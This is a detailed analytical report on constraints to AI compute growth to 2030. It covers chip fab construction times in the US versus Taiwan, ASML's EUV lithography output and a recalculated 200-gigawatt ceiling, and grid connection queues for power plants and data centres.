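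Congress has since eased these reviews. In August 2022 it made fabs eligible for FAST-41, a programme that gives a project a fixed review timetable and lets the public follow its progress, as CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. A law of October 2024 exempted certain fabs from federal environmental assessments, though according to Tom's Hardware this is still not enough to match Taiwan. The three laws left in place the state and local approvals and the Clean Air Act permits that the presidential advisers had identified as the main obstacle.

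Permits can also slow a fab after it opens, because engineers keep changing tools and processes to raise output, and each change may need approval. Oregon sets one emissions limit for a site and lets the company make changes within it without asking each time. Intel made 150–200 changes under such a permit at its fab in Aloha, and VerWey reports that the permit saved "hundreds of business days". This approach mainly helps existing sites, where it could shorten the yield ramp.

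### Law, working hours and experience

According to Exyte's figures, building a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, with eight of the extra months before construction and 11 during it. If the six months Taiwan takes before construction is about the shortest time in which anyone could design a fab and get it approved, permits can explain at most the eight extra months before construction, or about 40% of the gap. Design takes up some of those eight months too. Blaschitz says Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains, because the builders do this work every day and don't need the detail.

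Taiwanese crews also work around the clock, while American and European crews don't. A site that never stops has 168 working hours a week, and one that runs a ten-hour shift six days a week has 60. If every hour were equally productive, the same job would take 2.8 times as long at the second site. American construction takes only 1.8 times as long as Taiwanese construction, so working hours could account for the whole difference. They may not, because some tasks can't continue at night and night crews may get less done.

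Working longer hours at a site also requires more people. At 40 hours a week each, about 8,400 people would need 24 months to do 35 million hours of work, and about 15,500 would need 13 months. McKinsey describes a shortage of all types of construction workers in the United States, with fabs competing against housing and other projects for electricians. A chipmaker may be able to pay for night shifts, but in a small local labour market it may have to take the workers from its own next fab.

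Changes in construction times over the decades suggest that experience also matters. Companies began 55 new fabs in the United States in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s, and the average time to build one rose by 38%. China began 75 new fabs in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average fell from 747 days to 675. Fabs became more complex everywhere, but Taiwan, which kept building at a steady rate, needed only about a month longer in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

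VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permitting. But he measures from the start of construction, so permits needed before then can't explain the rise in construction times, though permits needed during construction might. Exyte's European figures also suggest that law matters less once building begins. Projects in Europe start construction four months sooner than those in the United States, but building takes 24 months in both places. Both lack night work on site and the constant practice that Taiwanese builders have.

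Permits and design probably account for up to two-fifths of the gap, and working hours and experience for most of the rest. The evidence doesn't allow a finer split, because the figures come from one company, Exyte, which sells fab construction, and three accounts of its views stress different causes. Tom's Hardware emphasises permits and round-the-clock work, Semiconductor Digest emphasises experience, and Exyte's website emphasises regulation and a less experienced workforce.

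### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, and broke ground in Phoenix in 2021. The table gives the dates for each of its fabs there as of early December 2026.

| Fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2021 | December 2022 | late 2024 |
| Second | by December 2022 | planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 | planned for the second half of 2027 |
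| Third | April 2025 | planned for September 2027 | planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | early work by April 2026 | not announced | not announced |
| Fifth | December 2026 | not announced | not announced |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years from the announcement to volume production, including two years after the first tools arrived. TSMC had trouble finding workers and fell behind on construction. Once the fab was running, it reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city doesn't give figures, but comparable yields would make sense because TSMC was already making this generation of chips in Taiwan and could apply what it had learned there.

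The second fab has taken longer, though construction did not cause the delay. In December 2022 TSMC (2022) announced that construction had begun and that it expected to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2026. It later moved the target to 2028. The structure was complete in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) puts the arrival of the tools in the last quarter of 2026, at least nine months later.

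*TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* reported that Wei brought the opening forward from 2028 to 2027 after a quarter of record earnings. The building was already up, so TSMC probably couldn't have saved a year just by working faster. The earlier schedule must have included time when TSMC chose to wait for customers, tools or staff, though its public dates don't show which.

The permit seems to have been on the critical path for the third fab, since TSMC started work within hours of receiving it (Wccftech, *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*). Politics may also have influenced the exact day, because the groundbreaking fell on President Trump's 100th day in office and the commerce secretary attended (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025). Tools are planned to arrive 29 months after the groundbreaking, which is longer than the same step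 took for the first fab.

That is a little surprising if builders learn from each project. The comparison is imperfect because TSMC celebrated the first batch of tools in 2022 while much of the site was still under construction, and the 2027 date may refer to a more complete building. But TSMC's public schedule doesn't yet show the company building its American fabs any faster.

TSMC is adding capacity by starting each fab long before the previous one is finished. In January 2026 it was still seeking permits for its fourth Arizona fab. By April it had begun early construction of that fab and of its first packaging plant in Phoenix, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). It broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December. Each project takes as long as before, but more of them can finish each year.

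### Samsung in Taylor, Texas

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor in November 2021. It planned to start construction in early 2022 and production about two and a half years later, in the second half of 2024, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces New $17 Billion Samsung Manufacturing Facility in Taylor* (2021). By December 2026, Samsung planned to begin operating the fab at the end of the month and reach full-scale production in early 2027, as EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* reported. The whole project will have taken about five years.

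Construction of Samsung's US chip plant ran late. Samsung's construction affiliate had planned to finish the building by April 2024, but it was only 91.8% complete in March 2025, and the affiliate moved the deadline to the end of October 2025. In July 2025 a person close to the project told Nikkei Asia that the process was "delayed because there are no customers" (reposted in Nenni, 2025, *Samsung delaying completion of US chip plant due to lack of customers*). Samsung had also planned to make 4-nanometre chips at the plant, but customers no longer wanted them by the time it was nearly ready, so Samsung switched to 2 nanometres. The company said that the project was going smoothly.

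Later that month Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla. Once Samsung had a large customer, the final stages went quickly. Tools began arriving about nine months after the contract, test production started at about 14 months, and full-scale production should start at about 18 months. Samsung brought test production forward because its advanced lines in South Korea were full.

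These dates imply that a lack of customers caused between six months and two years of the delay. Taylor will have needed a little under a year to go from its first tools to full-scale production. If the building had been ready and the tools had arrived in April 2024, production could have begun in early 2025, close to the original plan. Samsung will miss that date by about two years. Even if construction problems caused the building's entire 18-month slip, the tools could have come in October 2025, six months before they did. Nikkei's sources say Samsung let the building slip because it had nobody to make chips for, which suggests a figure near the upper end.

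A chipmaker without enough orders might finish a building and leave it empty, because most of a fab's cost is in its tools. Of the $17 billion that Samsung first planned to spend in Taylor, $6 billion was for buildings and site improvements and $11 billion for tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to Build $17 Billion Texas Fab*. Exyte puts equipment at more than 80% of a fab's cost. A chipmaker can therefore put up the building, which takes longest, wait for orders before buying most of the tools, and start production a year and a half after a customer signs. It still has to know which generation of chip to plan for, and Samsung first chose the wrong one.

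Samsung's second fab in Taylor should show how long a fab takes to build when there is enough demand. On its October 2026 earnings call, the company forecast that demand for its more advanced processes would far exceed capacity in 2027 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). It plans to break ground on the second fab by the end of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). The town's mayor said in August that the foundation work was already largely done (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*), so counting from the official start date will understate the construction time by several months. Industry observers expect production in 2030. That is about four years, even with customers waiting, a site next door and a crew that has just built the same kind of fab.

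## Making EUV lithography machines

EUV machines are the hardest tools for a chipmaker to get on time when fitting out a new fab. By July 2026, ASML had taken orders for nearly everything it could build in 2027. If Patel is right that these machines will be the binding constraint on AI chips from 2028 or 2029, ASML's output over the next few years will determine how much AI compute the world can add in 2030.

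### How the machine prints a layer

A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit from a stencil, called a mask, onto the coated wafer. Shorter-wavelength light can print finer patterns. The best machines of the previous generation use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 nanometres for EUV. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

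The machine makes EUV light by firing tens of thousands of molten tin droplets a second from a nozzle into a vacuum chamber, where a laser hits each one three times. Patel explains that the first pulse spreads the droplet out, the second gives it the right shape, and the third, at very high power, makes it emit EUV light. A curved mirror collects this light and sends it towards the mask.

Each mirror is coated with extremely thin layers. Every boundary between two layers reflects a little of the light, and the reflections reinforce each other only if the layers have exactly the right thickness. Even a good EUV mirror absorbs about 30% of the light. Less than 3% is left after ten mirrors, so the source has to be very powerful.

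The mask and the wafer ride on separate stages. The two stages move in opposite directions as light bounces off the mask and carries the pattern onto a 26-by-33-millimetre field of the wafer. The stage then moves the wafer to the next field, and the machine repeats the scan dozens of times to cover the wafer. Patel puts the stages' acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. Each layer must nevertheless line up with the ones below it to within about 3 nanometres. Because the errors of the parts add up, most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometre.

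### Why output is hard to raise

The machine has four main modules, and Patel says each has its own complicated supply chain. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe, where the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Patel counts more than 10,000 suppliers in all, many of which deal with companies such as Zeiss rather than ASML.

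Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so 65 machines a year need nearly 1,200. That is too few for mass production but a lot for specialists to make largely by hand. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and newcomers can't learn it quickly. A small flaw in a mirror's coating or curve can ruin the image.

ASML recently underestimated how many optics it would need for its older machines. In 2025 it expected to sell far fewer immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, and had Zeiss prepare for lower volumes. Demand held up, and the shortage of optics made deliveries weak in the first half of 2026, as ASML (2026) told investors in July. ASML and its suppliers then sped up enough to expect about 130 machines for the year, which would make up for the mistake within a year but only match 2025 output.

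ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven in the Netherlands. It then takes the machine apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, and puts it together and tests it again. Patel says this takes many months.

A few quarters before July 2026, an EUV machine took about 22 weeks from the start of work in ASML's clean rooms to shipment. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the company was trying to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster as AI demand outstrips*. Part of the saving comes from shortening tests, which Dassen says ASML can do without lowering quality. Customers test the machine again, but a fault that ASML misses in Veldhoven will take longer to fix once the machine is in Taiwan or Texas.

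ASML has limited space, so a shorter cycle time raises its output. If it builds 65 machines a year and each takes up a place for 22 weeks, it needs room for about 28 machines at a time. With a cycle time of 15.5 weeks, it could build about 92 a year in the same space. Building 110 a year would require room for about five more machines at a time, and ASML is making room by moving prototypes and research machines out of its production cabins. This calculation somewhat overstates the remaining gain because ASML had already begun to shorten the cycle in 2026.

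An EUV machine is delivered more than a year after it is ordered, TNW reports, although assembly takes about five months. The rest of the time is spent making the parts and waiting in the queue. Because production slots for 2027 are nearly full, a chipmaker that first orders in late 2026 will probably get its machine in 2028 and need several more months to install it. The lead time is therefore about two years, most of it spent waiting in the queue.

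### Output, orders and prices

ASML raised its plans repeatedly during 2026. The table shows its targets for standard EUV machines, which the industry calls low-NA to distinguish them from a newer type.

| Date of the plan | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 60 | 80 | – |
| July 2026 | 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study |
| October 2026 | 65 | about 85 | about 110, with ways to build more under study |

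The April figures come from RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders for* (2026). In its July results, ASML (2026) said it would expand capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Patel had predicted in March that ASML would make 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 by the end of the decade. ASML now hopes to reach the higher figure about two years earlier.

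ASML told investors that it could reach both targets in its existing clean rooms, partly because it and its suppliers had already invested in the items with the longest lead times. Later increases will be harder because, once ASML has used up this spare capacity, it will need more clean rooms, and Zeiss will need more equipment and more trained staff.

*ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported in July that investors welcomed the expansion as a sign that lithography would slow AI less than they had feared. But in October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that two increases of 30% would not be enough to meet demand, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September (Xinhua, *ASML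 explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026), but the site was still at the groundworks stage in late 2026 and can hardly add much capacity before the end of 2028.

Fouquet gave no figure for the shortfall, and customers' forecasts are an uncertain guide to it. A chipmaker that fears a shortage has a reason to ask for more machines than it needs. It also can't use them until it has clean-room space, and memory makers will have little new space before late 2027 or 2028. But chipmakers can't inflate demand by placing duplicate orders with another supplier, because only ASML makes EUV machines. ASML's statement is good evidence that the machines could become scarce about a year before Patel expected, but weaker evidence of how large the shortage would be.

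ASML will raise its prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment as AI*. The increase will add little to AI companies' costs. Patel puts the price of the three and a half machines that can print a gigawatt of chips in a year at about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the gigawatt. Even if ASML doubled its prices and chipmakers recovered the whole increase in one year, a gigawatt would cost only about 2% more. The real increase would be far smaller because the machines last for many years. Buyers could easily pay enough to make expansion profitable, but ASML and its suppliers have been through several slumps and are wary of building too much.

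### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 2 million whole-wafer exposures, 1.1 million of them for 3-nanometre logic and most of the rest for memory. At 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, three and a half machines can make that many exposures in a year.

To find the ceiling for 2030, he adds up the machines. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 in early 2026, and ASML would deliver 70 that year, 80 the next and 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700:

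700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

This is the most that chipmakers could produce in a year if they used every EUV machine in the world to make AI chips. Sam Altman has said he wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt of computing capacity a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output.

### Recalculating the ceiling

ASML now plans to deliver more machines. Starting from the middle of Patel's range, chipmakers will have about 755 by the end of 2030 if ASML delivers 65, 85 and 110 in successive years and then stays at 110 a year. A machine shipped in December 2030 can't print any chips that year, so a better count for 2030 includes only machines delivered by the end of 2029. This leaves about six months for transport and installation before mid-2030. That count is 645 machines, which gives a ceiling of about 185 gigawatts, slightly below Patel's.

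The speed of the machines matters more. ASML rates its current standard machine at 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure, and will introduce one rated at 260 in small numbers in 2027. It aims to reach about 330 in 2030 with a 1,000-watt light source.

The rated speed assumes a standard dose, the amount of light each square centimetre of the wafer receives. Many layers need a higher dose to print cleanly, so the machine scans them more slowly. Suppose a machine takes 16 seconds per wafer at the standard dose, with eight seconds to expose it and eight to load it, align it and move it from field to field. It can process 225 wafers an hour. If a layer needs three times the dose, exposure takes 24 seconds and the total rises to 32, so the machine processes only about 112 wafers an hour.

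Machines also lose time when they wait for wafers from earlier steps, switch between products or run tests. And 75 an hour is an average for all the machines in use, including early models that were much slower.

Epoch AI's estimate of advanced logic production in 2025 allows a rough check of Patel's average of 75 wafers an hour. It can't confirm that figure, but it counts against a much higher one. If all of the estimated 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers had needed 20 EUV exposures each, 110 to 120 machines working at Patel's rate could have handled the exposures. That is about half of the machines in service at the time. The rest were used to make memory or develop new processes, or were still being installed. If machines really averaged 110 wafers an hour, logic would have needed only about 80 of them, and it would be harder to account for the rest.

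The average will rise, however, which Patel says he left out for simplicity. ASML expects to deliver 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026 and about 45% more wafer capacity, which makes the average new machine about 12% faster. Raising the rating from 230 to 260 wafers an hour adds another 13%. If these gains apply to machines delivered from 2027 on and all older machines stay at 75 wafers an hour, the average reaches 83 in 2030 and the ceiling returns to about 205 gigawatts.

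| Assumptions for 2030 | Machines in use | Wafers an hour | Gigawatts if AI uses every machine | Gigawatts if AI uses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's | 700 | 75 | 200 | 100 |
| ASML's plans, counting installed machines | 645 | 75 | 185 | 90 |
| The same, with faster new machines | 645 | 83 | 205 | 100 |
| The same, with output up 30% again in 2029 | 678 | 84 | 215 | 110 |
| Every machine half as fast again | 645 | 112 | 275 | 140 |

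The last row shows what would happen if every machine in service gained as much speed as ASML hopes to add to its new models by 2030. That is very unlikely to happen by then, so 275 is a generous upper limit.

Another 30% increase in ASML's output in 2029 makes little difference to the number of machines in service by 2030, because most of those machines already exist or are in ASML's current plans. Even while output grows by 30% a year, the number of machines in service grows by only about a quarter.

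The number of exposures per gigawatt may also change. ASML told investors that new generations of both logic and memory use more EUV layers. If a gigawatt needed 2.5 million exposures instead of 2 million, every figure in the table would fall by a fifth. Chips that draw more power for their size would have the opposite effect, because a gigawatt would need fewer wafers. This would raise the ceiling in gigawatts without adding any computing power.

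The largest correction is for AI's share of the machines. Patel's figure of 20 to 30 gigawatts for 2026 implies that AI chips used 70 to 105 machines, or roughly a quarter to a third of the total. The rest print chips for phones, PCs, servers and cars. If AI's share rises to between half and three quarters by 2030, the world could make roughly 100 to 155 gigawatts of AI chips that year. Altman's gigawatt a week would take between a third and a half of that output.

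That is growth of 40–60% a year from about 25 gigawatts in 2026. New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Keeping up that pace within this limit would require chips to do 60–75% more computing per watt every year.

### Faster machines and upgrades

The quickest way to get more exposures is to speed up machines that chipmakers already own, which requires no new clean room and no place in ASML's queue. Many of the upgrades are mainly software, according to a July interview with Dassen (ASML, 2026), so they barely interrupt production. Making 300 machines 10% faster would add as much capacity as 30 new ones, nearly half the number ASML will deliver in 2026.

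Chipmakers are buying as many upgrades as they can. In July, ASML expected its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to grow by over 30% in 2026, and in October it raised that forecast to around 50%. It plans to offer more upgrades in 2027 and 2028.

A stronger light source saves the most time on the layers that need the most light. In the example above, doubling the power would cut the time for a triple-dose layer from 32 seconds to 20, increasing wafers per hour by 60%. For a standard-dose layer, the time would fall from 16 seconds to 12, increasing wafers per hour by a third. The stages and wafer loading limit these gains, and a fab also needs enough other tools to keep up with a faster lithography machine.

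### High-NA machines

NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. High-NA machines have larger mirrors and print finer patterns. They can print in one exposure some patterns that would require two or three exposures on a standard EUV machine, which is called multi-patterning. In principle, each High-NA machine could therefore replace more than one standard machine on the most demanding layers.

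Intel was the first to use High NA EUV machines in volume production, for some layers of a PC processor. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that yields match those of the standard machines. But ASML expected to sell only four or five in 2026. Samsung plans to begin volume production with them in 2028. An analyst on the July call cited TSMC's view that they were too expensive, but TSMC now plans to begin volume production with them around 2030.

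With today's masks, a High-NA machine also prints a field only half the usual size, which is too small for an AI processor that fills most of a full field. Chipmakers could join two exposures together, but this takes extra time and makes alignment harder. Masks twice as wide would solve the problem, and at TSMC's request, ASML is helping to lead a group of companies that will develop them. ASML expects these masks only in the first half of the 2030s, so High-NA machines will do little to raise the number of AI chips made in 2030.

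### Memory with less EUV

By Patel's figures, memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV exposures needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips. If memory makers used no EUV, the same machines could print about two-thirds more gigawatts of AI chips.

One way to reduce the need for EUV is 3D memory, which would stack memory cells instead of shrinking them. Makers of flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, already do this and don't need EUV. Making a 3D design relies more on depositing many layers and etching deep holes through them. The type of memory that AI processors use is harder to stack, however, because each cell has to hold an electric charge in a tiny capacitor.

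For now, memory makers are increasing their use of EUV. ASML says their newest generations of chips have more EUV layers, because a single EUV exposure costs less than several with an immersion machine. It expects its revenue from selling machines to memory makers to rise by over 75% in 2026. They would have little reason to buy so many machines if they planned to give up EUV in two or three years.

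Memory makers could also go back to multi-patterning with immersion machines, which would leave more EUV capacity for logic chips. To make the same number of memory chips, they would need more immersion machines, more etching and deposition tools and more clean-room space. Clean rooms are scarce, so this would make sense only if the shortage of EUV machines became worse than the shortage of clean rooms.

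### Older processes without EUV

Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre logic with DUV machines alone by splitting each fine layer into several coarser exposures. Chinese companies do this because they can't buy EUV machines. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, is a 7-nanometre design.

Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested using this capacity for AI. He estimated that Nvidia's B100, from 2024, was about three times as fast as the A100 at the same numerical precision. He attributed part of the gain to better design, which engineers could also apply to older processes. He supposed that the world might be able to make 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, enough for an extra 50 to 100 gigawatts.

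That looks too high. If a gigawatt takes as many wafers at 7 nanometres as at 3, the 1.8 million wafers a year would supply chips for about 33 gigawatts, and only if every current customer gave up its share. The chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, and at 40% of the usual exposures, each gigawatt would still occupy nearly one and a half EUV machines.

Dylan Patel objects that the A100 comparison understates the gap. Companies run a large AI model on many chips at once, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread one of its models over 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to move between chips. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper,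 when running certain models at high speed.

That example only partly supports his case. As he points out, Hopper and Blackwell are made with nearly the same manufacturing process, so most of the 20-fold difference must come from chip design, packaging and networking. Designers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip. Huawei has already put two chips in one package to make up for its older process. Patel replies that designers can do the same with 3-nanometre chips, so the newer process stays ahead.

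He concedes that companies may turn to 7-nanometre chips if compute becomes valuable enough. These chips would use more electricity for the same work, a serious drawback where power is short. If other customers gave up a third to a half of 7-nanometre production capacity, the chips could add perhaps 10 or 20 gigawatts of compute a year by the end of the decade. That would help, but it would not change the overall outlook.

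### Chinese machines and new light sources

Export restrictions bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own. Patel expects them to have working machines by 2030 but not to be making them in large numbers. ASML had working EUV machines in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make them accurate and reliable enough for mass production. China could move faster because it knows that the approach works and has many engineers working on it, but it would still need its own mirrors, stages and light sources.

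Patel is more confident about Chinese DUV machines. He thinks China will be able to make them without foreign parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls this number a shot in the dark. These machines would increase China's output of 7-nanometre chips, which don't need EUV machines and so would add to the number of logic chips that the EUV supply allows.

Some startups want to replace the tin droplets. The American company xLight is developing a free-electron laser, a type of particle accelerator that could supply several lithography machines with much stronger EUV light. This would help with the layers that need the most light, but each machine would still need Zeiss mirrors and fast, precise stages. The laser would therefore make each machine faster without increasing the number that ASML can build.

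Substrate, another American startup, wants to replace ASML's machine with one that prints chips using X-rays from a particle accelerator. Substrate would avoid ASML's supply chain but would have to create its own. If a new machine worked in 2026 and then took as long as EUV did to reach mass production, it would get there between 2031 and 2033.

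## Connecting data centres and power plants to the grid

Supplying a data centre from the public grid can involve two separate waits. A power plant needs permission to feed electricity into the grid, and the data centre needs permission to draw electricity from it.

A data centre doesn't have to wait for any particular power plant, because it can use whatever spare capacity the grid has, but data centres as a group need new plants. PJM, the largest US grid operator, forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres, according to the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states.

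### How a power plant connects

A developer enters the queue by sending a request to the grid operator, or to the local utility in regions without a separate operator. Engineers simulate the grid with the new plant running and look for lines or equipment it would overload. They then work out which upgrades would prevent the overloads and how much the developer would have to pay. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. The developer can then build the plant while the grid's owner builds the lines and substations that connect it.

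Many grid operators used to study connection requests one at a time, in the order they arrived, so a single withdrawal could delay everyone further back in the queue. Suppose a line has room for 300 megawatts and three developers each want to connect a 200-megawatt plant. The first can connect without an upgrade. The second would overload the line, so its developer is charged for the whole $60 million upgrade and withdraws. Engineers then have to study the third plant again, and its developer would have to pay for the upgrade instead.

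### How long power plants take

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collects grid connection queue records covering about 97% of US generating capacity. The table shows median times from *Queued Up*, the laboratory's annual survey (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), and later figures from other sources.

| Plants that began operating in | Months from request to operation | Months from agreement to operation |
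|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | 11 |
| 2008 | 22 | – |
| 2015 | 36 | 19 |
| 2024 | 55 | 35 |
| 2025 | 60–66 | – |
| First half of 2026 | 58 | – |

The American Public Power Association reports that the laboratory's 2026 edition gives a median of over five years for 2025. For the same year, Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026) gives five years, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 5.5. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies the laboratory's data, also reports the drop to 4.8 years in early 2026. That is encouraging, but half a year of completions is a small sample, and a few more plants from a fast region could produce the same drop.

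These medians cover only completed projects, which are a minority of those that enter the queue. Of the requests that developers made between 2000 and 2019, 19% had led to a working plant by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 72%. The working plants made up 13% of the capacity requested. Most of the projects behind the 55-month median applied around 2020 or earlier.

Withdrawals can also shorten the median wait without any project finishing sooner. If five projects would take three, four, five, six and seven years, the median is five. If the two slowest withdraw, it falls to four. Administrative changes can also make waits look shorter. In spring 2026, PJM made developers with unfinished requests from 2022 and 2023 reapply as new projects. If the records date these projects from the new application, their measured wait will leave out three or four years.

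The figure for 2024 probably understates the wait in most of the country, because 55% of the plants in that year's sample were in Texas, where connections are faster. Dates are also missing for more than a quarter of all operating plants.

### Study, construction and the developer's own delays

Engineers' studies take up much of the wait to connect a power plant to the grid, but most of the increase in that wait seems to have come after the studies finished. Between 2015 and 2024, the median time from connection request to operation rose by 19 months, while the time from connection agreement to operation rose by 16. The two figures come from different sets of plants, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of how much longer the studies took.

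Developers spend some of that time building the plant and its grid connection, and the rest on work that has little to do with the queue, such as finding a buyer for the electricity, getting permits and arranging finance. Solar plants finished in California since 2018 typically took more than four years after their developers signed an agreement. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to problems with buyers, permits and unfinished transmission lines. The data don't separate the grid owner's delays from the developer's.

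Study times have grown too, and many of the affected projects have yet to open. For agreements signed in 2025, the median wait after the request was well over three years. If those plants take another 35 months to open, the time from request to opening will be more than six years.

Many power projects with grid connection agreements will never open. By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 36% of those with agreements signed between 2000 and 2021. At the end of 2025, projects totalling 536 gigawatts had a signed or draft agreement, nearly three times the 183 gigawatts of data centres that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to plan for by 2032. But only about 45 of those 536 gigawatts were gas plants, which can run at any hour. Most of the rest was solar, wind and batteries, which supply much less energy over a year than they would if they ran at full capacity all year.

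### Group studies and fast tracks

FERC's Order 2023 requires grid operators to study connection requests in groups and split the cost of upgrades among the developers in each group. In the example above, the three developers would pay $20 million each. If one left, the other two would pay $30 million each, so a withdrawal can still disrupt the others' plans. To discourage weak projects, the order requires larger deposits and proof that the developer controls at least 90% of the site. It also fines grid operators that finish studies late. The order doesn't apply to Texas's main grid, which lies outside FERC's jurisdiction.

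Developers now give up sooner, which is the clearest sign that the order is working. Projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those withdrawn in 2024. When the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central US, gave one group of projects its first study results, developers dropped 126 projects totalling 28.5 gigawatts before engineers had spent time on the later, more detailed studies.

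The US interconnection queue shrank from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 at the end of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, attributes much of the decline to reforms by grid operators. But tax changes probably contributed to the wave of withdrawals in late 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)*. The shorter queue is therefore weak evidence that the connection process has become faster.

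The change of system also caused delays. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it cleared its backlog, and didn't close the application window for its first new group of requests until April 2026. A developer planning a gas plant in 2023 could have waited three years for PJM to begin studying it.

Fast tracks let some power plants skip ahead in the queue for a grid connection. PJM's takes up to ten large projects a year (Troutman Energy Report, *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track*, 2026) and opened on 31 July 2026 (Data Center Frontier, *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*). PJM's forecast implies about five gigawatts of extra data-centre demand a year, which ten plants averaging 500 megawatts would in theory cover. But the fast track shortens only the connection study, and developers still have to find turbines and build the plants. Advanced Energy United,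 whose members include renewable energy companies, complains that fast tracks have mostly helped expensive plants that burn fuel.

SPP has gone further for plants that supply only a nearby data centre. If the plant is no more than two substations away, SPP studies it separately and checks only its effect on the local grid. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, planned a similar process for plants that share a site with a large customer and send no power to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

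### How a data centre connects

A data centre usually applies to its local utility. In the region run by the grid operator PJM, the utility then reports the new demand to PJM and amends its own contract for transmission service. A customer can also request transmission service from PJM directly. Engineers check whether the lines and substations could carry the site's full demand at the busiest time of the year. If they couldn't, the grid's owner plans upgrades, the parties sign an agreement, and construction begins.

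Who pays for grid upgrades is less settled for data centres than for power plants, and other customers often share the cost. Buckeye, an electricity cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of new demand in the Virginia area, largely from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with Patel's estimate of $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI compute. AI companies could afford their own upgrades, and many would gladly pay for them if it got them connected sooner.

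A data centre takes 18–36 months to build, while grid work takes 5–10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The survey also gives the time from planning to connection in the main data-centre regions.

| Region | Lead time in years | Gigawatts operating | Gigawatts planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tokyo | 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Virginia | 7 | 11.3 | 37.5 |
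| London | 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Dallas | 2.5 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Mumbai | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

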